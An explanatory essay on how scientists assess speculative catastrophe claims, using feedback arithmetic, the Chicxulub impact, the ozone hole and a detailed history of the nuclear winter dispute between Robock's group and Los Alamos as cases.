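# How science receives and assesses speculative catastrophe mechanisms

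## Speculative catastrophe mechanisms and what becomes of them

A speculative catastrophe mechanism is a proposed chain of causes that ends in catastrophe and that nobody has observed from start to finish. One example is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Another is the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research rapidly accelerate AI progress. Scientists have usually observed some of the steps separately, such as fires making soot and soot absorbing light. Much of the argument over these mechanisms concerns whether the steps still hold when combined.

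The chain starts with a trigger, such as a war, an impact or the release of a gas. The trigger leads to harm through links, which are single causal steps that researchers can test or dispute separately. Many chains include a feedback, a process whose result strengthens (positive feedback) or weakens (negative feedback) its own cause. Some include a threshold, a level of pressure beyond which the system behaves differently. The harm at the end of the chain needs its own evidence, because showing that the sky would darken does not show that a famine would follow. A mechanism can lack some of these parts, as when an asteroid impact causes harm without any feedback.

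The conditional probability of a link is the probability that it holds, given that every link before it has held. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole chain, so four links at 0.8 each give about 0.41.

### Amplification and runaway

A positive feedback does not by itself imply a runaway, though people often assume that it does. The geophysicist Gerard Roe sets out the arithmetic in a review of feedback analysis (Roe (2008), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*). Let f, the feedback factor, be the share of the total change that the feedback adds back in. The total change is then the initial change plus f times the total change, and solving for the total gives

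total change = initial change / (1 − f)

For an initial warming of 1 °C, the sum builds up as follows.

| f | Initial change and successive additions (°C) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … | 2 °C |
| 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … | 10 °C |
| 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + … | no finite total |

At f = 0.9 the total warming levels off at ten times the initial warming, while at f = 1 every round adds as much as the one before and the total keeps growing. The two cases are easy to confuse if only the early rounds are observed. With an initial warming of 1 °C, the total after nine rounds of feedback is about 6.5 °C for f = 0.9 and 10 °C for f = 1.

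According to Roe, climate models give an f of about 0.65 for the Earth's climate, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C; with f at 0.65, the formula gives 3.4 °C. Lowering f by one standard deviation reduces the warming to 2.5 °C, while raising it by the same amount increases the warming to about 5.5 °C. Equal errors in f therefore produce very unequal errors in the predicted warming, with the larger errors in the dangerous direction of more warming.

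Feedbacks also compound. Roe gives the example of one that would multiply a change by 1.5 on its own and another that would double it. Their feedback factors, 1/3 and 1/2, add up to 5/6, so together they multiply the change by six. In Roe's simple model, the time a system needs to settle also grows with 1/(1 − f), so the full change takes longer to appear in a system close to runaway.

The terminology can mislead because it varies between papers. *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) uses "gain" for the quantity that Roe calls the feedback factor. So does a recent preprint, *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* (2026), where a gain of 0.605 gives a 2.53-fold amplification. That 0.605 also can't be compared directly with Roe's 0.65, because it covers only the temperature feedbacks and measures them from a different starting system. Roe warns that feedback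 factors are comparable only when the starting system, the one without feedback, is the same.

Researchers disagree about what happens at f = 1. Roe writes that growth cannot continue for ever in a real system, and that some process the formula omits must eventually bring a new balance. Roe and Marcia Baker had argued in 2007 that the lopsided uncertainty described above is built into the climate. In *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity* (2010), Zaliapin and Ghil reply that the formula keeps only the term proportional to the temperature change and drops the term in its square. Near f = 1 the proportional term shrinks towards zero, so the squared term can no longer be ignored. Once they restore it, the response at f = 1 is finite and the lopsidedness soon fades.

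They do accept that violent change can happen at a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system moves to a different state by its own dynamics and often cannot easily return. Their simple model of the planet's energy balance has two stable climates, the present one and a frozen "snowball Earth", separated by an unstable state about 10 °C colder than the present. Small pushes produce large changes only close to a tipping point. A system with two stable states also shows hysteresis, meaning that when the cause is reversed, the system does not switch back at the same point where it first changed.

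So assessing a claim about a "runaway" process requires both a value for f and the distance to the threshold. For the Earth, *Target atmospheric CO2* puts the forcing needed to approach either a snowball or a runaway greenhouse at roughly 10 to 25 watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre.

### Five outcomes

Claims of catastrophe end up accepted, refuted, bounded, reduced or still open. Specialists accept a claim when separate lines of evidence support its trigger, the main links in its causal chain and its harm. They refute it when an essential link fails a test. They bound it when an argument limits the probability or size of the catastrophe without modelling it in detail. They reduce it when the mechanism is real but better measurements or models lower its proponents' first estimate of the harm. The rest stay open, some for decades.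 Specialists can also accept one part of a claim, such as its trigger, while still disputing another, such as the size of its harm.

Full acceptance is uncommon enough that it helps to look closely at two cases and ask which observation brought it about.

### The end of the Cretaceous

About 66 million years ago the dinosaurs other than birds died out, together with many marine reptiles and most of the ocean's plankton. By the late 1970s geologists had no consensus on the cause. The many candidates included climate change, a reversal of Earth's magnetic field, a nearby supernova and a flood of fresh water from an Arctic lake.

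In *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (1980) originally wanted to know how long it took to form the one-centimetre layer of clay that marks the Cretaceous-Tertiary boundary near Gubbio, Italy. They hoped to estimate the time from the clay's iridium, a metal that is very scarce in the Earth's crust and reaches the sea floor in meteorite dust. Of the 28 elements they measured, 27 varied roughly together, but iridium increased about 30-fold at the boundary. The increase was about 160-fold in Denmark and about 20-fold in New Zealand.

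From this they proposed a complete mechanism in which an asteroid strikes and throws pulverised rock into the stratosphere, the dust spreads round the globe and blocks the sun for several years, photosynthesis stops, and food chains collapse. They scaled up from one real event, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, which put about 4 cubic kilometres of material into the stratosphere, where it stayed for two years or more. Their asteroid would have put up about a thousand times as much.

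Four estimates of the asteroid's diameter agreed on 10 km, give or take 4, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The estimate from collision rates assumes that impacts occur about as often as mass extinctions, which is part of what the hypothesis was meant to explain. Two others use the fraction of Krakatoa's debris that stayed aloft, which the team adopted because it was "the only relevant number available". The fourth, based on the darkness of the sky, gives only loose limits.

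A body of that size should also have left a crater about 200 km wide, and nobody knew of a suitable one. *Chicxulub crater* (Hildebrand, Penfield and colleagues, 1991) identified it as a circular structure 180 km across, buried under the Yucatán Peninsula in Mexico. Magnetic and gravity anomalies showed its outline. Rock from oil wells bore the marks of shock, and the once-molten rock inside the structure matched the chemistry of glass beads in the boundary layer. Geophysicists had interpreted the same anomalies as a crater ten years earlier, but in 1991 one team was still searching the sea floor off Nicaragua.

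The crater strengthened the hypothesis more than further iridium could have, because it was the predicted size and its rocks linked it to debris already found at the boundary. Schulte, Alegret and colleagues reviewed the worldwide record in *The Chicxulub Asteroid Impact and Mass Extinction at the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary* (2010) and concluded that the impact triggered the extinction. They found a single layer of ejecta that matches Chicxulub in composition and lies where the extinctions begin. The Jackson School of Geosciences' *Experts Reaffirm Asteroid Impact Caused Mass Extinction* describes critics' earlier argument that the impact came 300,000 years too early, which the layer's position exactly at the boundary directly counters.

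The remaining argument concerns the Deccan Traps, vast lava flows that erupted in India over the same period. In *End-Cretaceous extinction in Antarctica linked to both Deccan volcanism and meteorite impact*, Petersen, Dutton and Lohmann (2016) found two pulses of extinction on Seymour Island, Antarctica. The first coincides with a warming of 7.8 ± 3.3 °C at the start of the eruptions, and the second with a smaller warming at the time of the impact. Their evidence comes from one site, and they allow that vanishing ice may have exaggerated the local warming. *Recurring volcanic winters during the latest Cretaceous* adds measurements of sulphur in the lavas. The richest samples come from flows that erupted within the 100,000 years before the extinction, and the researchers think the eruptions released enough sulphur to cause repeated short spells of cold. Both results bear on how much life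 had already been weakened when the asteroid struck, but neither rules out the impact as a cause.

Alvarez and colleagues also suggested that impacts might explain the other great extinctions, but this extension of their claim has fared worse. Four decades later, the survey of crater ages in *Earth's Impact Events Through Geologic Time* still counts Chicxulub as the only convincing case. Iridium has also become weaker evidence of an impact. *Widespread elevated iridium in Upper Triassic–Lower Jurassic strata of the Newark Supergroup* (Tanner, Kyte and Puffer, 2020) traces at least some of the enrichments near the end-Triassic extinction to metal leached from nearby lavas.

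### The ozone layer

The second case began as a forecast in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift intact up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there would break them apart and free their chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a small amount can do a lot of damage to the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation.

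Ten years later, models still predicted only small ozone losses for at least the next decade. These models simulated a single column of air at 30° north, but people often took their results as valid for the whole globe. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that spring ozone over Antarctica had already fallen considerably. By 1984 the layer above the Halley research station was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, an account by Britain's research funding agency, UKRI. Because the circulation of the lower stratosphere seemed unchanged, Farman and colleagues suspected a chemical cause and suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic air unusually sensitive to chlorine.

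Ozone loss at a single station might have been an oddity, and Shanklin at first thought it might be peculiar to Antarctica and of purely scientific interest. *Continued decline of total ozone over Halley, Antarctica, since 1985* (Jones and Shanklin, 1995) reports that satellite data then showed the same loss across the whole continent. Meanwhile, in 1986, chemists proposed that the missing step was a set of reactions between chlorine compounds on the surfaces of cloud particles, which turn inactive chlorine into destructive forms. The link from chlorine to ozone loss held up, but the expectation that the loss would stay small was wrong because the models had left out the conditions under which the chemistry runs fastest.

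The deciding observation came from a routine record that British scientists had kept since 1957–58, long before anyone suspected CFCs. But by the time the measurements convinced people, a third of the spring ozone over Halley had gone.

### Why clean refutation is rare

Alvarez and colleagues rejected one rival explanation, that a supernova had supplied the iridium, only after two tests. A supernova should have delivered about one atom of plutonium-244 for every thousand atoms of iridium, and about half of that plutonium should still be in the clay. They found none, using a method that would have detected a tenth of the expected amount, but they did not call the result conclusive because seawater might have altered the deposit. They then compared the two stable isotopes of iridium, whose ratio can differ by as much as a factor of two from one supernova to another. The ratio in the boundary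 iridium matched that of ordinary solar-system iridium to within 1.5 percent.

Few catastrophe claims yield predictions that sharp, for a general reason that the physicist Pierre Duhem gave early in the twentieth century. A hypothesis is never tested alone, because the test also relies on assumptions about instruments, conditions and related theories. When the prediction fails, a defender can give up one of those assumptions and keep the hypothesis.

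The asteroid paper offers several such repairs. If no crater turned up, the object had probably fallen in the ocean, and the crater may have sunk into the mantle along with much of the old sea floor. If other extinction layers lacked iridium, those extinctions could have been caused by an icy comet, which would leave almost none. Dinosaur fossils in New Mexico seemed to date from after the plankton died out, but the team predicted that the dating would prove wrong.

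None of these repairs was dishonest, and the central hypothesis turned out to be right. A critic who took the missing crater as a refutation in 1985 would have been wrong. But defenders of a false claim can make the same kinds of repairs, so surviving criticism is weak evidence that a claim is true. A repair is worth more when it exposes the claim to a new test. The prediction about the dinosaur dates did this, because further work on the rocks could contradict it, whereas the suggestion that the crater had been lost with the sea floor gave researchers nothing to look for.

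Experiment cannot settle the matter either, because nobody can run the whole chain. Researchers can burn a test fire, measure a reaction in a flask or simulate an ocean, and each result applies to a link under the conditions of the test. A critic may weaken one link while its defenders find another route round it, and the two sides can go on like this for years. The asteroid had already fallen and left its debris in the rocks, and the ozone loss was under way when Farman and colleagues measured it. For a catastrophe that still lies in the future, evidence of that kind may arrive together with the harm, and the assessment has to proceed without it. It takes these steps in order:

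1. Break the claim into links and weigh the evidence for each at the scale the claim requires. Where several models exist, a model intercomparison, in which all of them run the same prescribed cases, lets researchers trace their differences.
2. Test for a threshold, estimate how far away it is, and find out whether the change would reverse.
3. Check the links against the past, looking for times when a similar trigger occurred and for what followed.
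4. Look for a bound, and allow for argument error, the possibility that a risk estimate is wrong because its theory, model or calculation is flawed.
5. Gather judgements by expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting probabilities from specialists. This matters most where data are thin, as with a cascade, in which the tipping of one system makes another more likely to tip.
6. Put a conditional probability on each link and multiply along the chain.
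7. Decide whether the dispute is still open, and name the observation that would close it.

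## Breaking the claim into links: nuclear winter

People who argue about nuclear winter as a single claim often agree on most of it, and writing it out as a chain shows where they part. The chain has eight links:

1. Governments use nuclear weapons against cities.
2. The explosions set buildings and their contents alight.
3. The fires turn part of this fuel into soot.
4. The soot rises above the rain.
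5. Up there it blocks sunlight.
6. The ground cools and rainfall drops.
7. Harvests fail.
8. People starve, many of them in countries that took no part in the war.

Researchers can find which link most affects the outcome by varying one link at a time between the lowest and highest values that informed people defend, holding the others fixed, and measuring how much the final result changes. A poorly understood link can still matter little if changing it barely affects the links after it.

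Modellers assume the first link, a war, rather than trying to predict it, and study what follows. Two scenarios have become standard. In the smaller one, India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and the burning cities put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the larger one, the United States and Russia use thousands of warheads, and the soot comes to 150 million tonnes. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) still uses these two scenarios.

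The fourth link depends on how high the soot rises. Rain and settling clear soot from the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, within days or weeks. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review by the US National Academies, explains that air in the stratosphere above mixes little from top to bottom and particles stay there for years. Soot can also climb by itself, a process called self-lofting. The dark particles absorb sunlight and warm the air around them, which rises and carries them up. A fire therefore doesn't have to push soot straight into the stratosphere, only high enough to escape the rain while the sun lifts it.

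### How much sunlight the soot blocks

The fifth link is simple enough to work out by hand. Optical depth measures how strongly a layer dims a beam of light. For soot it equals the mass above each square metre multiplied by the mass absorption coefficient, which is the area of light that one gram of soot effectively removes. Tami Bond and Robert Bergstrom, in a 2006 review of the measurements, recommended 7.5 square metres per gram for fresh soot in green light, give or take 1.2. The share of a direct sunbeam that gets through is then

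share let through = e^(−optical depth / cos θ)

where θ is the sun's angle from overhead. The Earth's surface measures 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Five million tonnes of soot (5 × 10¹² grams), spread evenly over it, comes to 0.0098 grams per square metre. The optical depth is 7.5 × 0.0098, or 0.074, and e^(−0.074) is 0.93.

| Soot aloft (million tonnes) | Grams per square metre | Optical depth | Let through, sun overhead | Let through, sun 60° from overhead |
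|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| 3.7 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.0098 | 0.074 | 93% | 86% |
| 150 | 0.29 | 2.2 | 11% | 1% |

The first two rows come from a Los Alamos study, discussed below, in which the fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot but only about 0.22 million tonnes rose above 12 km.

This rough calculation assumes the soot is spread evenly, though at first most of it would hang over the hemisphere where the war took place. It also leaves out scattering, which removes more light from the direct beam but lets some of it reach the ground from other directions. For the smaller war, the result is still close to that of a full climate model. Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, put 5 million tonnes of soot into such a model, and average sunlight at the surface fell by up to 15 watts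 per square metre, about 8 percent of the roughly 185 watts that normally arrive.

The calculation also gives a first indication that the amount of soot aloft matters more than how strongly the soot absorbs light. With 5 million tonnes aloft, varying the absorption coefficient across its whole stated range changes the share of direct light that gets through only from 92 to 94 percent. Disputed estimates of the soot aloft after the same India–Pakistan war range from 0.22 to 5 million tonnes, a factor of more than twenty, and this difference determines whether the dimming is noticeable at all. At these small amounts, each extra million tonnes removes about another 1.5 percent of the direct light. The height the soot reaches affects the amount aloft and also determines whether the dimming lasts weeks or years.

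### From 1983 to the Kuwait oil fires

The idea began in 1982, when Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated that wildland fires burning for two months after a nuclear war would spread 200 to 400 million tonnes of particles over half the Northern Hemisphere. A year later, Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan added burning cities in *Nuclear Winter*, the paper that made the term famous. According to the National Academies' summary, the paper's baseline war of 5,000 megatons produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, 30 percent of it light-absorbing black carbon. Temperatures in the continental interiors fell by as much as 35 °C, though the team expected the oceans to reduce this cooling by about 30 percent. The lowest temperatures on land were about −23 °C.

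These temperatures came from a model of a single column of air, the same simplification that misled ozone researchers in the early 1980s. A single column has no boundary between land and sea, so a correction for the effect of the oceans had to be added by hand.

The US National Research Council reviewed the claim in 1985. In its baseline scenario, a 6,500-megaton war produced 180 million tonnes of smoke, and temperatures fell by 10 to 20 °C within 10 to 25 days. Across all its scenarios, the smoke ranged from 20 to 650 million tonnes, a factor of more than thirty. The assumed size of the war explained part of that range, but it varied less than threefold, so most of the range had to come from assumptions about the fires.

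In 1986 Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado, published a milder result from a better model. Their three-dimensional model included an ocean that released heat to the land and rain that washed out smoke during the first weeks. The continents still cooled, but less and for a shorter time. Schneider and Thompson judged the most apocalyptic global conclusions of the first papers vanishingly improbable, and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". The two scientists did not dismiss the danger to food, since a few degrees of cooling in the growing season can ruin a crop.

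The Kuwait oil fires of 1991 then accidentally tested several links. Carl Sagan warned in public that smoke from burning wells could reach the upper atmosphere and disrupt harvests in South Asia. Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells alight, and the fires lasted for months. The smoke made the day as dim as dusk over parts of the Gulf and cooled the ground beneath it by several degrees, but very little rose out of the lower atmosphere, and it did not disrupt Asia's harvests. Sagan later counted the forecast among his errors.

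The Kuwait fires therefore supported the links from smoke to darkness and from darkness to cooling, but were evidence against the lofting link. Robock (1991) found more support for the cooling link in forest fires. Days under the smoke clouds were 1.5 to 7 °C cooler than the US National Weather Service had forecast, while nights were as forecast. Defenders of nuclear winter could reply that oil wells burn as hundreds of separate small fires, each too weak to drive smoke high, whereas the fires in a burning city can merge into one. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim depend on how cities burn, and hardly anyone published on the subject for more than a decade.

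### The revival

Work resumed in 2007 with a smaller war and a closer look at the fuel. Toon, Turco and colleagues, in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, estimated the soot from each bomb by a multiplication:

soot aloft = people per km² × fuel per person × area burned × share of fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share that escapes the rain

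They assumed 11 tonnes of fuel per person, halved for poorer countries, and 13 square kilometres burned per bomb, the area that burned at Hiroshima. The amount of soot depends heavily on population density. They estimated that fifty such bombs would make 0.85 million tonnes of soot in Israel, 1.2 million in the United States and 5.22 million in China.

Robock's group assumed that a war between India and Pakistan would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper troposphere. In their model, the world cooled by up to 1.25 °C and lost about 10 percent of its rainfall, and the effects lasted roughly ten years. The cooling was far smaller than in the superpower wars of the 1980s papers, but it lasted longer because, in the newer model, sunlight lifted the soot high into the stratosphere. An anonymous referee wrote in *Interactive comment on “Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts”*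 (2007) that this self-lofting "completely governs the result", and the dispute of the following decade supported that view.

Mills, Toon and colleagues simulated the same war again in 2014, in *Multi-decadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*. According to UCAR's *Regional nuclear war would have global reach* (2014), their model combined atmospheric chemistry with the oceans, land surface and sea ice. In the simulation, surface temperatures fell to the lowest in a thousand years, and frosts shortened the growing season in the world's farming regions by up to 40 days in the second to fifth years. The soot also heated the upper stratosphere by more than 80 °C, which sped up the reactions that destroy ozone and removed 20 to 50 percent of it over populated areas. The cold outlasted much of the soot because a cooled ocean takes decades to warm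 again.

For the larger war, *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) reports a simulation of 150 million tonnes of soot in one climate model and compares it with an older run in another. Global average temperature fell by more than 8 °C in both. The newer model let the particles grow into branching clumps, which shortened their stay in the air but did not weaken their effect on climate. The agreement is good evidence for the links from soot to cooling but no evidence for the earlier links, because both models were given the 150 million tonnes as an input.

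Xia, Robock and colleagues modelled the last link, from climate to famine, in *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022). They fed the simulated climates into models of crops and fisheries, then calculated how many people the remaining food could support if countries stopped trading. Two years after the war, about 250 million people would be without food if it had produced 5 million tonnes of soot, and more than 5 billion if it had produced 150 million tonnes. Both figures depend on strong assumptions about behaviour, especially trade, but the difference between them comes mainly from the amount of soot.

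### Los Alamos and the source of the soot

In all of these studies, the researchers chose the amount of soot and its starting height, then ran the climate model. Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, tried to calculate both from the fires themselves. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, they simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, then put the smoke into the same NCAR climate model that Mills's team had used. The simulated fires made 3.7 million tonnes of soot, nearly all of which stayed below about 12 km, and no nuclear winter followed.

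Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, set the assumptions of the two teams against each other.

| | Mills, Toon and colleagues | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel per square centimetre | 12.6 to 94.5 g in the main target cities | about 1 g, from a suburb of Atlanta |
| Kind of fire | firestorm | mass fire, short of a firestorm |
| Fuel turned into soot | a small fraction, from published emission factors | all carbon in the burned fuel |
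| Air above the fire | fire clouds, in simplified form; 20% of soot rained out | dry and stable; no fire clouds |
| Soot produced or injected | 5 million tonnes | 3.7 million tonnes |
| Where the soot starts | about 9 to 13.5 km | mostly below 9 km |
| What happens to it | 60–70% in the stratosphere within weeks | 78% of the low soot rained out within two months |

The two soot totals are roughly similar because differences in their assumptions offset each other. The Los Alamos team modeled fires with far less fuel but assumed that all the carbon in it became soot, which the team later estimated overstates the soot 10- to 100-fold. With that correction, the fires would have produced 0.04 to 0.37 million tonnes.

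Reisner and colleagues also tested which link was decisive. They put 5 million tonnes of soot into the climate model at the height Mills's team had chosen, and changed nothing else. The world cooled by up to 2 °C, much as in the earlier studies. With the soot from their own fire model, the statistically significant effects on temperature were small and ended within five years. So the two groups agree on what soot in the upper atmosphere does to the climate, and the outcome depends on how much of it gets there.

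Robock, Toon and Bardeen published a comment in 2019, and the Los Alamos team answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (Reisner, Koo and colleagues, 2019). Their main disagreement was over fuel. In a firestorm, many blazes merge under a single rising column and draw air in from all sides. Analysts concluded from the mass fires of the Second World War that a firestorm needs at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre, light winds, an area of at least about 1.3 square kilometres, and half the buildings alight at once. Robock's group calculated that the Atlanta suburb held only 0.14 grams per square centimetre in the area that a 15-kiloton bomb would burn, and 0.91 over the whole simulated district, which made a firestorm impossible from the start.

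The Los Alamos team reran the fire simulation with more fuel. Raising the load from 1 to 4 grams doubled the soot, but raising it to 72 grams increased the soot only about sixfold. The team attributed this to a lack of oxygen, because an intense fire uses it up faster than the surrounding air can replace it. A sixfold increase from 3.7 million tonnes of soot gives about 22 million. If the share that rose above 12 km stayed at the original 6 percent, about 1.3 million tonnes would get there, well short of 5 million. But there is no good reason to expect the share to stay the same, because a hotter fire drives its smoke higher. The extra runs therefore narrow the dispute about soot production but don't resolve the one about lofting.

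The teams also disagree about whether such a fire could start. The Los Alamos team conceded that they had not produced a firestorm and argued that one is unlikely in India or Pakistan, where concrete is the main building material. Concrete buildings burn poorly, and the blast would turn many of them into rubble that smothers the flames. Robock has answered that the contents of a concrete building are the fuel. Neither side had surveyed what Indian and Pakistani buildings contain, which would take only ordinary fieldwork.

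Later evidence on clouds somewhat favours Robock's group. Water vapour in a large fire's plume condenses and releases heat, which lifts the smoke further, and the Los Alamos simulation left this out. The reply granted that the point needed more research, but noted that such a cloud also rains, and that the rain might remove more soot than the 20 percent Mills's team had assumed. This rain can be heavy. At Hiroshima, according to *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* (1986), black rain began within 20 minutes of the blast, and parts of the city received 5 to 10 cm in one to three hours.

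Wildfires show that sunlight can heat smoke enough to lift it higher into the stratosphere, a process called self-lofting. Smoke from fires in British Columbia entered the stratosphere in August 2017, and Yu, Toon and colleagues reported in 2019 that it then rose from 12 to 23 km within two months. When researchers later simulated the same fires with the Los Alamos codes, including condensing water raised the smoke by another 5 km. Over a burning city, that extra height could determine whether soot rains out or stays in the atmosphere. But the wildfire smoke contained only about 2 percent black carbon, and the plume decayed faster than a standard model predicted, so it isn't a direct proxy for smoke from a burning city.

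The wartime record is less useful than one would expect. American bombers burned 461 square kilometres of 69 Japanese cities between February and August 1945, about a third of the 1,300 square kilometres that would burn in the India–Pakistan scenario. At the same amount of soot per square kilometre, those raids would have released about 1.8 million tonnes, enough by simple proportion to cause a few tenths of a degree of cooling. Robock and Zambri (2018) looked for this cooling and could not formally detect it. They attribute this to uncertainty about how much smoke reached the stratosphere and to poor records of sunlight and temperature, and they hold that the result does not invalidate the theory. That is fair, because the records could miss a cooling this small, but it also means that the only time cities burned on anything like the required scale provided no evidence for the claim.

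### The Livermore study

A third team could test whether fuel alone explained the disagreement. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020) simulated individual fire plumes with a weather model and passed the soot to a global climate model. They worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the other American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons.

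The researchers found that the amount of cooling depended on what burned. According to ZME Science, fires in dense cities would cool the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, about three times the effect of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, while fires in suburbs would have little or no effect. The dense-city case assumed 16 grams of fuel per square centimetre, all of it burned, and the researchers called that figure uncertain. The two cases, which differ in their fuel, come close to the results of the two earlier camps.

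The effect on climate depends on how high the smoke rises, which is largely determined by fuel. The decisive question for whether this war would cause a nuclear winter is therefore how much combustible material the target cities hold and how much of it would burn after a blast. Reisner doesn't treat the catastrophe as impossible. Hess reports that Reisner estimated in 2019 that a significant effect on climate would require attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities in a region. In the same year, though, Reisner's simulations failed to produce a firestorm over Los Angeles or Chicago even with a 100-kiloton bomb.

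Different parts of the nuclear winter claim have had different outcomes among the five. Specialists accept that millions of tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet for years. Later models predicted less extreme temperatures than those of 1983. Specialists have not yet settled whether a given war would put that much soot there.

### Do positions follow institutions?

An easy explanation for the dispute is that weapons laboratories play down the effects of weapons and university scientists who favour disarmament play them up. Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019) introduced Los Alamos as the place "where they make, among other things, nuclear weapons". Funding gives this suspicion some support. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, helped pay for the Los Alamos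 study. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with an interest in catastrophic risks, has given grants to the Rutgers and Colorado researchers. Rutgers University's list of Robock's publications also includes newspaper articles that argue against nuclear weapons.

The explanation predicts results poorly. Livermore also designs weapons, and its team found substantial cooling from fires in dense cities. Schneider and Thompson, who weakened the 1983 claim most, worked at NCAR, a civilian institute, and so did Mills. The Los Alamos team published a run in which 5 million tonnes of soot at altitude caused nearly as much cooling as their opponents had predicted. A team determined to discredit the hypothesis could have left that run out.

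Affiliation did influence the work in a more specific way. Hess writes that Reisner's team were reluctant to model a foreign city as a nuclear target because they worked at a weapons laboratory. They chose an American suburb for which they had data, and much of their result depends on that suburb's low fuel load. Nobody had to want a particular answer for this to happen. Readers can check this kind of influence, unlike guesses about motive, because it shows up in the assumptions.

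The small size of the field is a separate difficulty. When a Swiss-led group modelled the regional war in 2013, the journal's editor disclosed that one of the two referee reports he had invited came from Toon (Geer, 2013, *Interactive comment on "Climate and chemistry effects of a regional scale nuclear conflict"*). Toon was an obvious choice because he was among the few people who knew the subject. But if the same few people write the main papers and review the others, several papers that agree represent fewer independent judgements than their number suggests.

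Ossoff (2016) describes disarmament advocates who cite the studies as a moral argument against nuclear weapons, and analysts who cite them as a reason to keep deterrence strong. It also describes sceptics, including the French and Russian governments, who consider the studies uninformative or too inconclusive to affect policy. The same physics supports the first two positions, so it is hard to tell from a person's policy position which links they accept.

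### The National Academies report

In the defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress directed the NNSA to commission an independent review from the National Academies. The NNSA had also helped to fund the Los Alamos study. The committee heard from Robock and Toon, and from Reisner and two of his Los Alamos colleagues. In its report, it criticised both camps, objecting to scenarios with unrealistically large arsenals and to simple assumptions about smoke height, and finding that existing fire models can't capture rubble, humidity and terrain.

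The committee set out four wars in the Northern Hemisphere for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and assumed that countries would use about half of their stockpiles. The largest involves fewer than half of the 4,400 warheads assumed for the 150-million-tonne case in Xia's famine study. The review covers the effects of smoke but not those of radioactive fallout.

The committee divided the path from explosion to famine into six stages and looked for gaps in each. It found knowledge of the climate system relatively solid, and uncertainty greatest about the fires and their emissions near the start and the effects on food, services and society near the end. It also noted that, in between, predictions for the ocean rest on a single model and the removal of soot by rain remains a major unknown. Los Alamos and its critics likewise fought over the early links, but they hardly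 touched the late ones, although whether cooling becomes famine depends on trade, stored food and what farmers plant next.

Overall uncertainty increases along many chains, and the committee writes that it always does, but a link can also reduce the uncertainty it receives. By the optical calculation above, 150 million tonnes of soot lets through 11 percent of direct overhead sunlight and 300 million lets through about 1 percent. Doubling the soot makes little difference to a farmer who has already lost 89 percent of the direct light. The committee notes that the dimming may level off in this way. Uncertainty about soot therefore weakens forecasts of smaller wars the most, because the light lost in those wars rises almost in proportion to the soot.

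The report gives no outcome for any of its four wars. The committee did no modelling of its own, and it explains that compounding uncertainty, missing data and a lack of validated models prevent precise estimates for a given war. Its reluctance to give a single number is understandable, but it left out a conditional statement that the published work supports, including the work from Los Alamos, which is that if about 5 million tonnes of soot reached the upper atmosphere, the world would cool by roughly 1 to 2 °C for several years. Without that statement, a reader could see only that every stage is uncertain and miss how much the opposing teams agree on.

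The committee recommends addressing the gaps with a set of model intercomparisons, a method climate researchers have used for decades. Currently, one team changes the war, the fuel, the fire model and the climate model at once, so nobody can tell which change produced the different result. In an intercomparison, several fire models would simulate the same city block burning under the same weather, and several plume models would then take the same fire as input. Each stage would pass a low and a high case to the next as fixed inputs, so that climate modellers, for example, could compare their models at a set amount and height of soot without waiting for fire scientists to agree.

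Comparing models would not be enough alone. Models that share code share its mistakes, and the Mills and Los Alamos teams agreed about the climate partly because they used the same climate model. Nor can a comparison show what is inside an apartment block in Karachi. The committee therefore also asks for maps of urban fuel and field measurements of what burning towns emit. Researchers could first check that a fire model reproduces the smoke heights of the 2017 wildfires, then run it in moist air with surveyed fuel from real target cities. That would test the disputed link much more directly than another climate simulation that starts from 5 million tonnes of soot.

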